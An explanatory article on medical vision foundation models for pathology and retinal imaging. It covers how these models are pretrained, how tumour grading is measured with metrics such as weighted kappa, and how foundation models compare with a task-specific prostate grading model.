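# How far medical vision foundation models can be trusted: tumour grading and screening

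## What are medical vision foundation models, and what are they asked to decide?

A medical vision foundation model is a large neural network that converts medical images into lists of numbers, which much smaller programs then use to make a diagnosis. The part of the network that converts the images is called the encoder, and the list of numbers it produces for one image is called an embedding. Developers train the model once, on about a million to a couple of billion images, usually with no diagnoses attached, and then reuse it for many tasks. Some models take chest X-rays or photographs of the retina. Others take whole-slide images, which are high-resolution scans of the glass slides that pathologists examine under a microscope.

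The older approach was to train a separate model for each question, using images that experts had labelled for it. *A General-Purpose Self-Supervised Model for Computational Pathology* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023) points out that pathology has thousands of possible diagnoses. Many of the diseases are too rare, or their images too expensive to label, for this approach to work everywhere. Eye hospitals similarly have huge archives of images and too few specialists to label them. *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images* (Zhou, Chia and colleagues, 2023) defines a foundation model as a large model that learns from a vast quantity of unlabelled data and then adapts to a wide range of tasks.

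The term "foundation model" is used somewhat loosely. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their encoder, UNI, still needed work before it could count as a foundation model for every use in pathology. The journal version, *Towards a General-Purpose Foundation Model for Computational Pathology* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2024), keeps some of that caution in the word "Towards", but most other researchers call UNI a foundation model.

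### Pretraining without labels

Without labels, training needs some other task whose answer a computer can check. In pathology the usual choice is self-distillation, mostly in a version called DINOv2, which researchers first built for ordinary photographs. Chen and colleagues describe how it works for UNI:

1. The program takes a small square of tissue image and makes two altered copies of it, for instance by cropping, flipping or shifting the colours.
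2. One network, the student, receives the copies with random patches blanked out. A second network of the same design, the teacher, receives them whole.
3. Training adjusts the student until its summary of one copy comes close to the teacher's summary of the other. At each blanked patch, the student's output also has to come close to what the teacher produced from the visible tissue.
4. The teacher's weights then move slightly towards the student's. In symbols, θ_teacher ← m·θ_teacher + (1 − m)·θ_student, with m just below 1, so the teacher is a running average of past students.

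Nobody supplies a diagnosis at any point, and nothing in the procedure mentions cancer.

An encoder can succeed at this task by giving every image the same embedding. The student and teacher outputs then match perfectly, but the encoder is useless. DINOv2 therefore includes a term that pushes embeddings apart, based on the logarithm of the distance between each embedding and its nearest neighbour. Zimmermann, Vorontsov and colleagues (2024), in *Virchow2*, noticed that this term causes problems on tissue, because two squares of healthy muscle can look almost identical and the term grows without limit as the distance between their embeddings approaches zero. They replaced it with a term whose push stays bounded. They also changed the cropping, because the standard recipe stretches each crop to a fixed size, which distorts cell shape, and cell shape is part of what pathologists grade. The team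 instead cut 224-pixel windows out of a larger 392-pixel region with hardly any resizing.

CONCH, another pathology encoder, learns from images paired with text. In *A visual-language foundation model for computational pathology*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected tissue images and their captions from research articles and teaching material. One encoder handles the image, another handles the text, and training moves each image's embedding closer to that of its caption. A third network learns to write the caption word by word. After this training, a user can write the candidate diagnoses as text and pick the one whose embedding is closest to the image's, with no further training. Lu and colleagues do not expect this method to be accurate enough for most clinical uses yet, and they also tested the encoder with classifiers trained on labelled cases.

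RETFound, the retinal model of Zhou and colleagues, uses a third method. Its developers hide most of an eye image (75% in the examples they show) and train the network to rebuild the missing pixels. They made two models, one for colour photographs of the back of the eye and one for optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to image the retina in cross-section. Both started from a network already trained on everyday photographs.

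| Model | Training set | Pretraining task | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 100,130,900 tissue images from 100,426 slides | Self-distillation | Chen and colleagues |
| Virchow2 | About 2 billion tissue images from 3.1 million slides | Self-distillation, adapted to tissue | Zimmermann and colleagues |
| CONCH | 1.17 million image–caption pairs | Image–text matching and caption writing | Lu and colleagues |
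| RETFound | 904,170 eye photographs and 736,442 OCT scans | Rebuilding hidden parts of the image | Zhou and colleagues |

Even a total of a million images can come from relatively few people. Nearly nine in ten of RETFound's images come from 37,401 patients, all with diabetes, at a single London hospital. Virchow2's slides come from 225,401 patients. Of those patients, 57% were treated elsewhere and had their slides sent to Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York for a second opinion, but they account for only 15% of the slides.

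None of the four is new any more. *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 pathology encoders. The latest are UNI's successor UNI2-h, from January 2025, and H-Optimus-1, from March 2025, which was trained on more than a million slides. UNI2-h learned from more than 200 million image patches, according to *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025). Newer models followed in 2026, including an encoder built from 104,569 publicly available slides, described in *DaX* (2026). In July, *End-to-end multimodal pathology foundation model with clinical dialogue* (Vorontsov, Shaikovski and colleagues, 2026) presented PRISM2, which learned from 2.3 million slides and works on the slide as a whole.

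Still, researchers keep testing the older models. Huang and Razavian (2026) used UNI and RETFound in *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models*, and a review, *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, uses RETFound as its example for the eye.

### One prostate biopsy, from glass to grade

Suppose a man has a suspicious blood test and a urologist uses a needle to take several thin cores of tissue from his prostate. The laboratory preserves the cores, slices them, puts the slices on glass and stains them with haematoxylin and eosin, which turns cell nuclei purple and most of the rest pink. A scanner then produces a whole-slide image.

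That image is too big for an encoder to process at once, so software cuts it into tiles. A standard slide may yield tens of thousands of them, according to *A whole-slide foundation model for digital pathology from real-world data* (2024). In the pipeline that Chen and colleagues use, software separates tissue from bare glass by colour saturation, then cuts the tissue into squares of 256 by 256 pixels. At the usual 20× magnification, a pixel covers about half a micrometre, so a tile is roughly an eighth of a millimetre across, which is enough to fit a small gland or part of a larger one.

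Each tile goes through the encoder, which is frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed for this task. The encoder turns each tile into a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 1,024 numbers for UNI and 2,560 for Virchow2. The pipeline then has to combine the embeddings from all the slide's tiles into one answer.

A plain average would do this badly. If 30 tiles out of 400 contain cancer, the other 370 drown them out. Most pipelines use attention-based pooling instead. A small network gives each tile k a score s_k, and the pipeline converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

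a_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The embedding of the slide is the weighted sum Σ_k a_k·h_k, where h_k is the embedding of tile k (in practice after a small layer has compressed it) and a_k is its weight. Training requires only the grade of the whole slide, not an outline of the tumour, because tiles that help to predict the grade end up with larger weights. However, the sum does not depend on the order of the tiles, so the slide's embedding does not record which tiles were adjacent.

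A small final layer, the classifier, turns the slide's embedding into a probability for benign tissue and for each of the five cancer grades. For this biopsy, it might give 2% for benign tissue and 14%, 55%, 24%, 4% and 1% for grades 1 to 5. The pipeline reports grade 2, the most probable, and a pathologist may or may not see that grade 3 had a 24% probability.

### The grading scales

The five grades are the ISUP grade groups, named after the International Society of Urological Pathology. They are based on the older Gleason system, in which a pathologist assesses how well the cancer still forms glands. The glands are separate and recognisable in pattern 3, fused or poorly formed in pattern 4, and almost absent in pattern 5. For a biopsy, the pathologist records the most extensive pattern first and then the worst of any others.

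A score of 3+3 is ISUP group 1, 3+4 is group 2, and 4+3 is group 3. Any score totalling 8 is group 4, and 9 or 10 is group 5. Scores in groups 2 and 3 both total 7 and differ only in which pattern takes up more of the tissue. Doctors commonly offer men in group 1 active surveillance, which means regular checks instead of immediate treatment, while for men in higher groups they also consider surgery or radiotherapy.

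Pathologists grade breast cancer with the Nottingham system. They score three features from 1 to 3 each: how much the tumour still forms tubes, how irregular its nuclei look, and how many cells are dividing. A total of 3 to 5 is grade 1, 6 or 7 is grade 2, and 8 or 9 is grade 3. Oncologists consider the grade along with tumour size, spread and hormone receptors when they decide on drug treatment.

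### How much of the model gets retrained

The biopsy above went through a frozen encoder with a small trainable part on top. In Chen and colleagues' set-up, the trainable part has about a million adjustable numbers, compared with some 300 million in an encoder of UNI's type. For single images, it can be just one linear layer, which is called linear probing. Freezing the encoder reduces the computation needed for training, and it is sometimes the only option because, as Huang and Razavian note, some developers release embeddings but not weights.

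Full fine-tuning uses the labelled images to adjust the encoder as well as the classifier. Zhou and colleagues adapt RETFound in this way. Pretraining took two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors, while fine-tuning on 1,000 images took a little over an hour on a single modest one. If a frozen encoder gives nearly the same embedding to two kinds of gland, no classifier on top can separate them. Fine-tuning can adjust the encoder to distinguish them if there are enough labelled examples, but with few examples it can also fit chance features of those images.

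A task-specific model replaces the general-purpose encoder with one trained for the task. Ji, Zelic and colleagues (2026) study one such model, GleasonAI, in *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology*. Its developers trained the encoder, pooling and classifier together for prostate grading. Building and checking it involved more than 100,000 biopsy cores from 15 centres in 11 countries. GleasonAI also uses attention-based pooling, so it differs from a pipeline built on UNI mainly in where the encoder came from. Ji and colleagues compare it with models that use frozen UNI and Virchow2 encoders, with pooling and classifier layers of the same design trained on the same data.

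### Measuring the answers

Breast screening involves a yes-or-no decision about whether a woman may have cancer. Suppose 1,000 women attend screening and 10 of them have cancer. A model flags 9 of those 10, as well as 99 of the 990 women without cancer.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of diseased people whom the model flags: 9 of 10, or 90%.
- **Specificity** is the share of healthy people whom it leaves alone: 891 of 990, also 90%.
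- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged people who have the disease: 9 of 108, about 8%.
- **Negative predictive value** is the share of unflagged people who do not: 891 of 892, about 99.9%.

A predictive value means little without knowing who was tested. The 8% is low because the disease is rare, and the same model's positive answers would be right far more often in a pathology laboratory. In one of the two Swedish biopsy collections that Ji and colleagues examined, 913 of 2,093 cores contained cancer, since the men already had a diagnosis. With 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a model would flag about 822 malignant cores and 118 benign ones there, so a positive answer would be right 87% of the time.

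All four figures also depend on the decision threshold, the probability above which an answer counts as positive. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on this threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. If two cancers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two benign samples score 0.6 and 0.1, the cancer scores higher in three of the four cancer–benign pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

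If every score is halved, the ranking is the same and the AUC is still 0.75, but with a threshold of 0.5 the model no longer flags anything. A model can therefore rank cases well while its probabilities are far off, so calibration needs its own check. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens, so of 100 cases to which it gives an 80% chance of cancer, about 80 should turn out to be cancer. If only 60 do, the model is overconfident. Huang and Razavian define calibration formally as P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p, which means that among all the answers to which the model assigns probability p, a share p is correct. No real model is perfectly calibrated, and researchers summarise the gap with scores such as the expected calibration error.

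Grading requires a further measure, because calling a group 2 tumour group 3 is a smaller mistake than calling it group 5. The usual one is weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises larger errors more.

### Screening, detection and grading

Screening programmes test people who aren't known to have the disease being screened for, such as women of a certain age invited for a mammogram, or people with diabetes whose eyes seem healthy. The model is used to decide whether the image shows signs of disease. A positive result leads to further tests, such as more images, an appointment with an eye specialist or perhaps a biopsy. Most false alarms are corrected at this stage, after causing worry and taking up clinic time. A false negative is harder to catch. A woman whose cancer is missed gets a reassuring letter and an appointment a year or more away. Unless a radiologist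 also read her mammogram and saw the cancer, the mistake goes unnoticed until the next round of screening or until she finds a lump.

Detecting cancer in a biopsy image is much the same task, but a doctor already suspects that the patient has cancer. If the model reports cancer, a pathologist checks the slide and can overrule the model within minutes. A cancer the model misses may still be caught, as long as a pathologist reads the negative slides. Another core from the same man may contain the tumour, and a urologist who still finds the blood tests suspicious can repeat the biopsy. These protections are weaker if a hospital uses the model to decide which slides nobody needs to read.

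Grading takes place after a patient is found to have cancer, and the grade directly affects the choice of treatment. A suspicious mammogram is followed by a biopsy before any operation, but no comparable routine test checks a tumour's grade before treatment. A second pathologist may review the slide, or doctors may question the grade at the treatment-planning meeting if it fits badly with the scans. In prostate cancer, a man whose tumour is graded too low may go on surveillance, where a later biopsy can reveal the error, possibly after the cancer has grown. If the grade is too high and he chooses surgery, a pathologist may well discover the error, but only after the prostate has been removed.

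## Why is a tumour harder to grade than to find?

Two pathologists examined 74 slides from ten surgically removed prostates and agreed on every slide about whether it contained cancer. They agreed less on what the cancer looked like, with a kappa of 0.82 for the main Gleason pattern and 0.73 for the secondary one, where 1 is perfect agreement. The study, *Reliability of whole mount radical prostatectomy histopathology as the ground truth*, is small, but models show a similar gap.

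Bulten, Pinckaers and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Gleason Grading of Prostate Biopsies using Deep Learning*, trained a model on biopsies from one Dutch hospital. On 100 held-out biopsies, it separated cancer from benign tissue with an AUC of 0.984, but the AUC fell to 0.904 for separating grade group 2 or higher from everything milder. The gap was much smaller on their full test set of 535 biopsies, where the AUCs were 0.990 and 0.978. Chaurasia, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *A generalised vision transformer-based self-supervised model for diagnosing and grading prostate cancer*, fine-tuned an encoder pretrained with DINOv2. It reached a kappa of 0.967 for telling benign tiles from malignant ones, and 0.841 for telling Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5 apart.

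### Where the lines fall

A biopsy either contains cancer or it doesn't, although a pathologist sometimes needs an extra stain to tell whether a tiny suspicious area is cancer. Aggressiveness has no such natural divide. Glands lose their shape gradually, and the Gleason system divides that range into categories. A tumour with 45% pattern 4 looks almost the same as one with 55%, but the first falls into ISUP group 2 and the second into group 3. A tumour with 10% looks quite different from one with 45%, but both fall into group 2.

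In *Identification of areas of grading difficulties in prostate cancer*, Egevad, Swanberg and colleagues (2020) studied where these lines are hard to draw. Twenty-three specialists from around the world voted on photographs of 87 biopsies, a set that deliberately included difficult cases. In 36 biopsies, no grade received two-thirds of the votes. Two of the team then reviewed those 36 to find out what the experts disagreed about, and compared the votes with the output of an AI system trained on Swedish biopsies.

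| What the experts disagreed about | Cases | What the AI system chose |
|---|---|---|
| 3+3 with glands cut at an angle, or 3+4 with poorly formed or fused glands | 13 | 3+4 in 8 |
| 4+3 or 4+4 | 8 | 4+4 in 4 |
| 3+4 or 4+3 | 7 | 4+3 in 6 |
| Whether a small area of pattern 5 is present | 6 | Pattern 5 in 2 |
| Other | 2 | 3+3 in one, 4+3 in the other |

The most common dispute comes from how a laboratory slices tissue. If the blade catches only the edge of a normal-looking round gland, the slice shows a small clump of cells with hardly any opening in the middle, which is also how a poorly formed pattern 4 gland looks. The grading rules require more than an occasional gland like this before a tumour counts as pattern 4, so the pathologist has to judge both what each gland is and whether there are enough poorly formed ones. Even when pathologists agree on the pattern of each gland, they may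 differ over whether a tumour is 3+4 or 4+3, because they estimate by eye whether pattern 4 covers slightly more or less than half of it.

Experts disagree most about grades in the middle of the scale. When one expert gave a score of 3+3, another gave the same score 71% of the time. When one gave 4+3, another agreed only 44% of the time, and gave 3+4 27% of the time and 4+4 19% of the time. This is partly because a middle grade can be scored too high or too low, whereas a grade at the end of the scale can be wrong in only one direction. Bulten and colleagues' model also made most of its errors by confusing group 2 with group 3 or group 4 with group 5.

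Prostate cancer may even be one of the easier cancers to grade. Egevad and colleagues note that the Gleason system is based only on the architecture of the glands, which it describes in some detail. In other systems, pathologists sort nuclei into mildly, moderately or severely abnormal, with much less guidance on where one category ends. The Nottingham system for breast cancer includes a score of this type.

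### What the line between patterns 3 and 4 decides

Suppose a man has a tumour confined to the prostate, more than ten years of life expectancy, and a blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) of 6 ng/mL. Cornford, Tilki and colleagues (2026), in *EAU-EANM-ESTRO-ESUR-ISUP-SIOG Guidelines on Prostate Cancer*, the main European guideline, give quite different advice depending on how much pattern 4 the pathologist reports:

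- If all of the cancer is pattern 3, he is in group 1 and his disease is low-risk. The guideline strongly recommends active surveillance.
- If there is a little pattern 4, he is in group 2. Doctors can offer surveillance in selected cases, for example if pattern 4 makes up less than 10% and only a few cores contain cancer. The recommendation is weak, and the guideline warns of a possible increase in the risk that the cancer spreads.
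- If pattern 4 predominates, he is in group 3, and the guideline strongly recommends against surveillance. His options include surgery, or radiotherapy that in most cases comes with four to six months of hormone treatment.

A dozen doubtful glands can therefore change a man's recommendation for surveillance from strong to weak. The amount of pattern 4 also matters within group 2. *Outcomes of patients with favorable intermediate risk Gleason grade group 2* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) linked having more than 25% pattern 4 to worse outcomes after surgery. Doctors have not settled how far surveillance should extend into group 2, and UroToday's *The Daily Triage of Grade Group 2 Prostate Cancer* (2026) describes the evidence as conflicting.

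The guideline also excludes anyone whose biopsy shows cribriform growth, a form of pattern 4 in which cancer cells make a sheet full of holes. Deciding whether this growth is present is harder than finding cancer, although both are yes-or-no questions. *Finding Holes* (Szolnoky, Blilie and colleagues, 2026) compared nine expert pathologists on 88 slides, and each expert's average kappa with the others ranged from 0.35 to 0.62. Their model reached 0.66. Grading is evidently hard both because the patterns look alike and because the scale has several steps.

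### How much pathologists disagree in practice

Egevad and colleagues chose difficult cases on purpose, so their figures overstate the disagreement in routine work. By contrast, *Expected impact of MRI-targeted biopsy interreader variability among uropathologists*, a study done before a Finnish screening trial, found good to excellent agreement on grade. But it also cites earlier work in which 10–13% of patients would have received different treatment advice after a second reading of their biopsies.

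Grading still varies widely in routine practice. Ji and colleagues cite a Dutch study of 35,258 patients in which more than half of the laboratories differed significantly from the national average in how they graded. In 71% of laboratories, pathologists differed significantly from each other in how often they gave grade 1. Differences in patients could explain some of the variation between laboratories, but are less likely to explain the variation between colleagues who share the same stream of cases.

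The errors also tend to be grades that are too low. *Low‐risk prostate lesions*, an evidence review, summarises a study in which 73 pathologists and 12 trainees graded biopsies whose grades experts had already agreed on. They graded 22.5% of the cases too low and 7.0% too high.

Such disagreement affects both how a model is trained and how it is tested, because the labels used for both are pathologists' opinions. Bulten and colleagues took their training labels from the hospital's original reports with the help of software, and those labels had a kappa of 0.853 with the consensus of three experienced specialists. The model reached 0.918 against the same consensus. Fifteen outside readers had kappas from 0.473 to 0.947, and the model did better than 10 of them. A model can be more accurate than its labels when their errors are scattered, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel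 out over thousands of biopsies. However, if most of a hospital's pathologists call doubtful glands pattern 4, the model will learn to do the same, and its answers will be marked correct when tested against those pathologists' labels.

### Weighted kappa, with an example

The weighted kappa in studies of grading is mostly the quadratic kind. *DR|GRADUATE* (2019), a paper on grading diabetic eye disease, gives the usual formula:

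κ = 1 − (Σ w_ij·O_ij) / (Σ w_ij·E_ij), with w_ij = (i − j)² / (C − 1)²

O_ij is the number of cases that one grader put in grade i and the other in grade j. E_ij is the number expected by chance if each grader used each grade as often as they did but assigned the grades to cases at random. C is the number of grades, and w_ij is the penalty, which rises with the square of the distance between grades i and j, so an error of two steps carries four times the penalty of an error of one.

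Suppose a pathologist and a model grade 60 tumours on a three-step scale.

| | Model: grade 1 | Model: grade 2 | Model: grade 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologist: grade 1 | 14 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| Pathologist: grade 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Pathologist: grade 3 | 1 | 5 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

With three grades, a one-step error has a weight of 1/4 and a two-step error has a weight of 1. There are 20 one-step errors and 2 two-step errors, so the observed disagreement is 20 × 1/4 + 2 × 1 = 7. By chance, each of the nine cells would hold 20 × 20 / 60 = 6.67 tumours. The four cells for one-step errors would contribute 6.67 and the two cells for two-step errors 13.33, so the disagreement expected by chance is 20. Kappa is 1 − 7/20 = 0.65.

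We now add 60 benign samples, coded as grade 0, and assume the model recognises all of them and grades the tumours exactly as before. With four categories, the weights for one, two and three steps are 1/9, 4/9 and 1. The observed disagreement is 20 × 1/9 + 2 × 4/9 = 3.11. The disagreement expected by chance is 35.56, because random pairing would often match a benign sample with a grade 3 tumour, the error with the largest weight. Kappa is now 1 − 3.11/35.56 = 0.91. Even if the model mistook 4 of the benign samples for grade 1, kappa would still be 0.90.

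So kappa can rise from 0.65 to 0.91 without any improvement in how tumours are graded. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, warns that kappa depends on the mix of cases and advises researchers to also report results for each class separately. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) quotes Kraemer and colleagues, who consider it well known that high reliability is hard to achieve when the subjects are all very similar. In this view, the dependence is not a flaw, because a low kappa among cancers correctly reflects that cancers are harder to tell from each other than from healthy tissue. But a kappa that includes benign samples still mixes detection with grading, and a doctor who already knows that the patient has cancer needs the figure for cancers alone.

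### Ten thousand Swedish biopsy cores

Few studies report both detection and grading results on as many biopsies as Ji and colleagues do. They tested the task-specific model GleasonAI on 10,366 cores from 1,028 men in 14 Swedish regions. None of the clinics or laboratories had supplied training data. The slides dated from 1998 to 2015, and the team scanned all of them on the same type of modern scanner.

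The men came from two collections, ProMort I and ProMort II. Researchers built each by matching men who had died of prostate cancer with men who were still alive at the time. ProMort I covers low- and intermediate-risk disease, while ProMort II covers every cancer that had not spread at diagnosis. One pathologist regraded the cores by current rules without knowing the original diagnosis or who had died, and these grades were the reference.

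| | ProMort I | ProMort II |
|---|---|---|
| Cores (of which malignant) | 2,093 (913) | 8,273 (3,220) |
| AUC for detecting cancer | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| Sensitivity | 96.9% | 96.2% |
| Specificity | 93.2% | 92.1% |
| Weighted kappa for ISUP grade, all cores | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Weighted kappa for ISUP grade, malignant cores | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the malignant cores are 0.66–0.75 and 0.66–0.71, well below 0.86. Some of this drop arises as it did in the worked example, because more than half of the cores were benign and the model recognised over 92% of those. The rest comes from the difficulty of grading malignant cores, but the kappas alone cannot show how much each contributes.

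The errors at each grade are better evidence of the difficulty. Agreement with the pathologist was highest for benign and grade 5 cores. The model graded most grade 2 and grade 4 cores within one step of the pathologist, but it spread grade 3 cores across grades 2 to 5. A man with a grade 3 tumour could therefore get a result that made him a candidate for surveillance or put him in the highest risk group. Kappa on malignant cores was 0.57 in both collections with linear weights, which count a two-step error only twice as much as a one-step error.

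Kappa also varied more between regions when only malignant cores were counted. In ProMort II, it ranged from 0.80 to 0.92 on all cores and from 0.52 to 0.78 on malignant cores. Kristianstad had the lowest kappa for malignant cores in ProMort II (0.52) but the highest in ProMort I (0.81), which makes it hard to attribute the low figure to the local laboratory. Some of the regional samples are small, and Ji and colleagues note that the range resembles that of GleasonAI's earlier external tests and the usual range among pathologists, about 0.5 to 0.8.

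The model was compared directly with pathologists on two subsets. The first was 548 malignant cores from ProMort I on which two pathologists had disagreed, so a third had to decide. The pathologists' average kappas with each other were 0.57, 0.64 and 0.67, and the model's average with them was 0.62. The second was a sample of 347 cores from ProMort II, where the pathologists scored 0.90 to 0.94 and the model 0.90. The model was therefore within the human range on the first subset and at its lower edge on the second. But the human range moved from around 0.6 to above 0.9 with the choice of cores, so "as good as a pathologist" means little unless one knows which cores the pathologists were reading. The two pathologists from Bologna agreed most closely, at 0.96 in the ProMort II sample, and each agreed less well with their Swedish colleague, perhaps because the two shared some grading habits.

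### UNI and Virchow2 on the same slides

Ji and colleagues adapted the frozen UNI and Virchow2 encoders for grading. Both found more cancers than GleasonAI on the same cores, but also raised more false alarms. In ProMort II, GleasonAI missed 122 of the 3,220 malignant cores, while UNI missed about 26 and Virchow2 about 16. GleasonAI called 401 benign cores malignant, compared with roughly 670 for UNI and 540 for Virchow2.

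GleasonAI agreed slightly better with the pathologist on the Gleason score, with a kappa of 0.83 on all ProMort II cores, against 0.80 for UNI and 0.81 for Virchow2. This does not prove that GleasonAI is better at grading, because the figures include benign cores, on which the foundation models raised more false alarms. Ji and colleagues give no separate kappa for the foundation models on malignant cores. The three models were practically equal in their chance of putting two cores of different grades in the right order (0.929 for GleasonAI, 0.930 for UNI and 0.935 for Virchow2).

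Slide age made more of a difference. The team sampled the cores so that each of five periods had a similar mix of grades. GleasonAI's kappa for ISUP grade was 0.83 on slides from 1998–2001 and 0.87 on slides from 2012–2015. All three models did about equally well on recent slides, but UNI and Virchow2 got progressively worse as the slides got older. Ji and colleagues plot this decline but don't give the values. They suggest that an encoder trained together with the classifier can learn to ignore fading and old processing methods, which a frozen encoder cannot do.

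This is plausible, but the comparison was exploratory, and several of the people who ran it had developed GleasonAI. Three of them also declare shares in the company Clinsight. The comparison used UNI and Virchow2 without fine-tuning them for the task, so the result applies to frozen encoders and may not hold for foundation models in general.

### Should the reference be a pathologist or the patient's fate?

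Pathologists grade tumours to predict how they will behave, so it seems odd to judge a model by whether it agrees with a pathologist when hospital records may show what happened to the patient. *Morphology Predicts Grade, Transcriptomics Predicts Nodal Status*, a 2026 paper on prostate cancer, puts typical agreement among experts at a kappa of about 0.79 and calls it a ceiling on human reproducibility. When a model's agreement exceeds that level, it is hard to tell whether the model has become better at grading or only at imitating one group of graders.

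Ji and colleagues checked GleasonAI's grades against deaths from prostate cancer in 965 of the men. They report hazard ratios, which here compare the death rate in each group with the rate among men whom the model placed in grade 1. The ratio was 1.27 for grade 2, 2.51 for grade 3 and 3.68 for a score of 4+4. Within grade 5 it rose from 4.72 for 4+5 to 6.84 for 5+5. The model had learned only from pathologists' grades, so those grades must contain a good deal of information about survival.

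The confidence interval for the grade 2 figure runs from 0.90 to 1.80, so the study could not show any difference in deaths between grades 1 and 2. Egevad and colleagues' experts disagreed most about this boundary. Men in grade 3, by contrast, died of the disease at about twice the rate of men in grade 2. On this evidence, confusing grade 2 (3+4) with grade 3 (4+3) looks more serious than confusing grade 1 with grade 2, although treatment may have narrowed the difference in deaths between grades 1 and 2. The model also graded 58 of the men as benign. All 58 had been diagnosed with prostate cancer, and 18 later died of it.

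The study had no comparable set of pathologists' grades for each patient, so it cannot show whether the model predicted death better than a pathologist would have. Wulczyn, Nagpal and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading*, made that comparison on prostates removed at an Austrian hospital. Their model measured the percentage of each Gleason pattern, and a regression turned the percentages into a risk score. They judged the score by the C-index, a version of the AUC for survival, which is the chance that, of two patients, the one who died sooner had the higher score. Among 1,517 patients, the model reached 0.87 and the grades in the original reports 0.79. When the team divided the score into five groups to match the usual scale, the C-index fell to 0.85, so the grouping itself may have lost a little information.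 Pathologists had put 436 of the patients in grade groups 3 to 5. The model put 181 of these in its two lowest groups, and none of the 181 died of prostate cancer.

Developers can also train models without Gleason patterns, as the review *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* recommends. In *Deep learning from routine histology improves risk stratification for biochemical recurrence*, Grisi, Faryna and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether PSA would rise again after surgery, using the foundation models UNI, Virchow2 and H-optimus-0 as frozen encoders. Virchow2 was the most reliable of the three when all the training patients came from one Dutch hospital, with C-indices of 0.66 to 0.70 on patients from the United States, Brazil and Germany. Adding the image-based score to CAPRA-S, a standard clinical risk score, gave a small but consistent improvement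 across four groups of patients, raising the C-index from 0.725–0.772 to 0.749–0.788.

Outcomes are also an imperfect reference. Deaths from prostate cancer are rare and slow to occur. Wulczyn and colleagues followed 1,517 patients for a median of about 11 years and counted only 53 such deaths, and the confidence interval for the model's advantage is wide, from 0.01 to 0.15. Recurrence comes sooner, but its definition varies. Three of Grisi and colleagues' test groups required two PSA readings of at least 0.2 ng/mL, while the German group required a single reading of 0.1.

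Treatment is a bigger problem, particularly for biopsies. If surgery cures a man's dangerous tumour, he is recorded as a survivor, and a model trained on those records learns that such tissue is harmless. Wulczyn and colleagues used removed prostates partly because treatment varies so much after a biopsy. Yet biopsy grades have the most influence on the choice between surveillance and surgery. Long follow-up also requires old slides, on which UNI and Virchow2 did worse.

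Grades are still useful even though pathologists disagree on them. In *Inter-observer variability of cribriform architecture and percent Gleason pattern 4*, pathologists agreed only moderately on grade groups, but higher grades from every pathologist were associated with more recurrences. Guidelines use these grades to define their treatment recommendations, and a pathologist can check a grade by looking at the slide, while nobody can check a predicted risk of death that way.

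For a tool that reports Gleason grades, agreement with several independent pathologists is still a more practical test than patient follow-up, provided that agreement on cancers is reported separately. Follow-up is more useful for deciding where to draw the lines between grades. Egevad and colleagues want researchers to find out which reading of the disputed patterns best predicts patients' outcomes, and then adjust AI systems to match it.

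## Do foundation models grade tumours better than models trained only for grading?

Researchers had good task-specific models for grading prostate cancer before most of today's pathology foundation models existed. Teams in the worldwide PANDA competition trained models on 10,616 biopsies from a Dutch and a Swedish hospital. A group of these models matched specialist pathologists on biopsies from other countries and continents, according to *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer* (2022).

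Ji and colleagues mention that UNI later reached a kappa of 0.946 on the PANDA biopsies. That figure includes benign biopsies, and it doesn't show how well a task-specific model would have done with the same data. A fair comparison requires training both kinds of model on the same graded slides and testing them on the same new patients.

### More than 100,000 biopsies

*Foundation Models* (Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of this kind. It compares GleasonAI, a model trained only for grading, with two foundation models, UNI and Virchow2, used as frozen encoders. The data are the more than 100,000 biopsies, from 7,342 patients, on which the team built and checked GleasonAI. The foundation models were useful when graded slides were scarce, but GleasonAI caught up with them when slides were plentiful and did better in some tests.

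On patients from outside hospitals, the foundation models had an advantage over GleasonAI only when training used between 1% and 15% of the graded slides, according to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the study by the consulting company OwnYourAI. With more slides, GleasonAI was slightly ahead. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), which later tested the same three models, put the training set at 51,247 slides. If the percentages refer to that set, the foundation models were ahead with roughly 500 to 7,700 slides. Few laboratories have 7,700 graded slides of one tumour type, so for most cancers the results from small training sets are probably more relevant.

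Mulliqi and colleagues also found that extensive training on graded slides greatly reduced clinically significant grading errors. OwnYourAI reports that increasing the training data from 1% to 100% of the full set cut these errors by 69.7% for GleasonAI, 20.9% for UNI and 19.1% for Virchow2. These percentages measure how much each model improved with more slides, so they don't show which model made the fewest errors. For example, if GleasonAI began with 100 errors and UNI with 40, these reductions would leave GleasonAI with about 30 errors and UNI with about 32.

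With the full training set, GleasonAI's lead is small and doesn't hold in every region. In Ji and colleagues' Swedish test, it had the highest kappa for the Gleason score in four of the five ProMort I regions but only seven of the 14 ProMort II regions. It came second in all the other regions.

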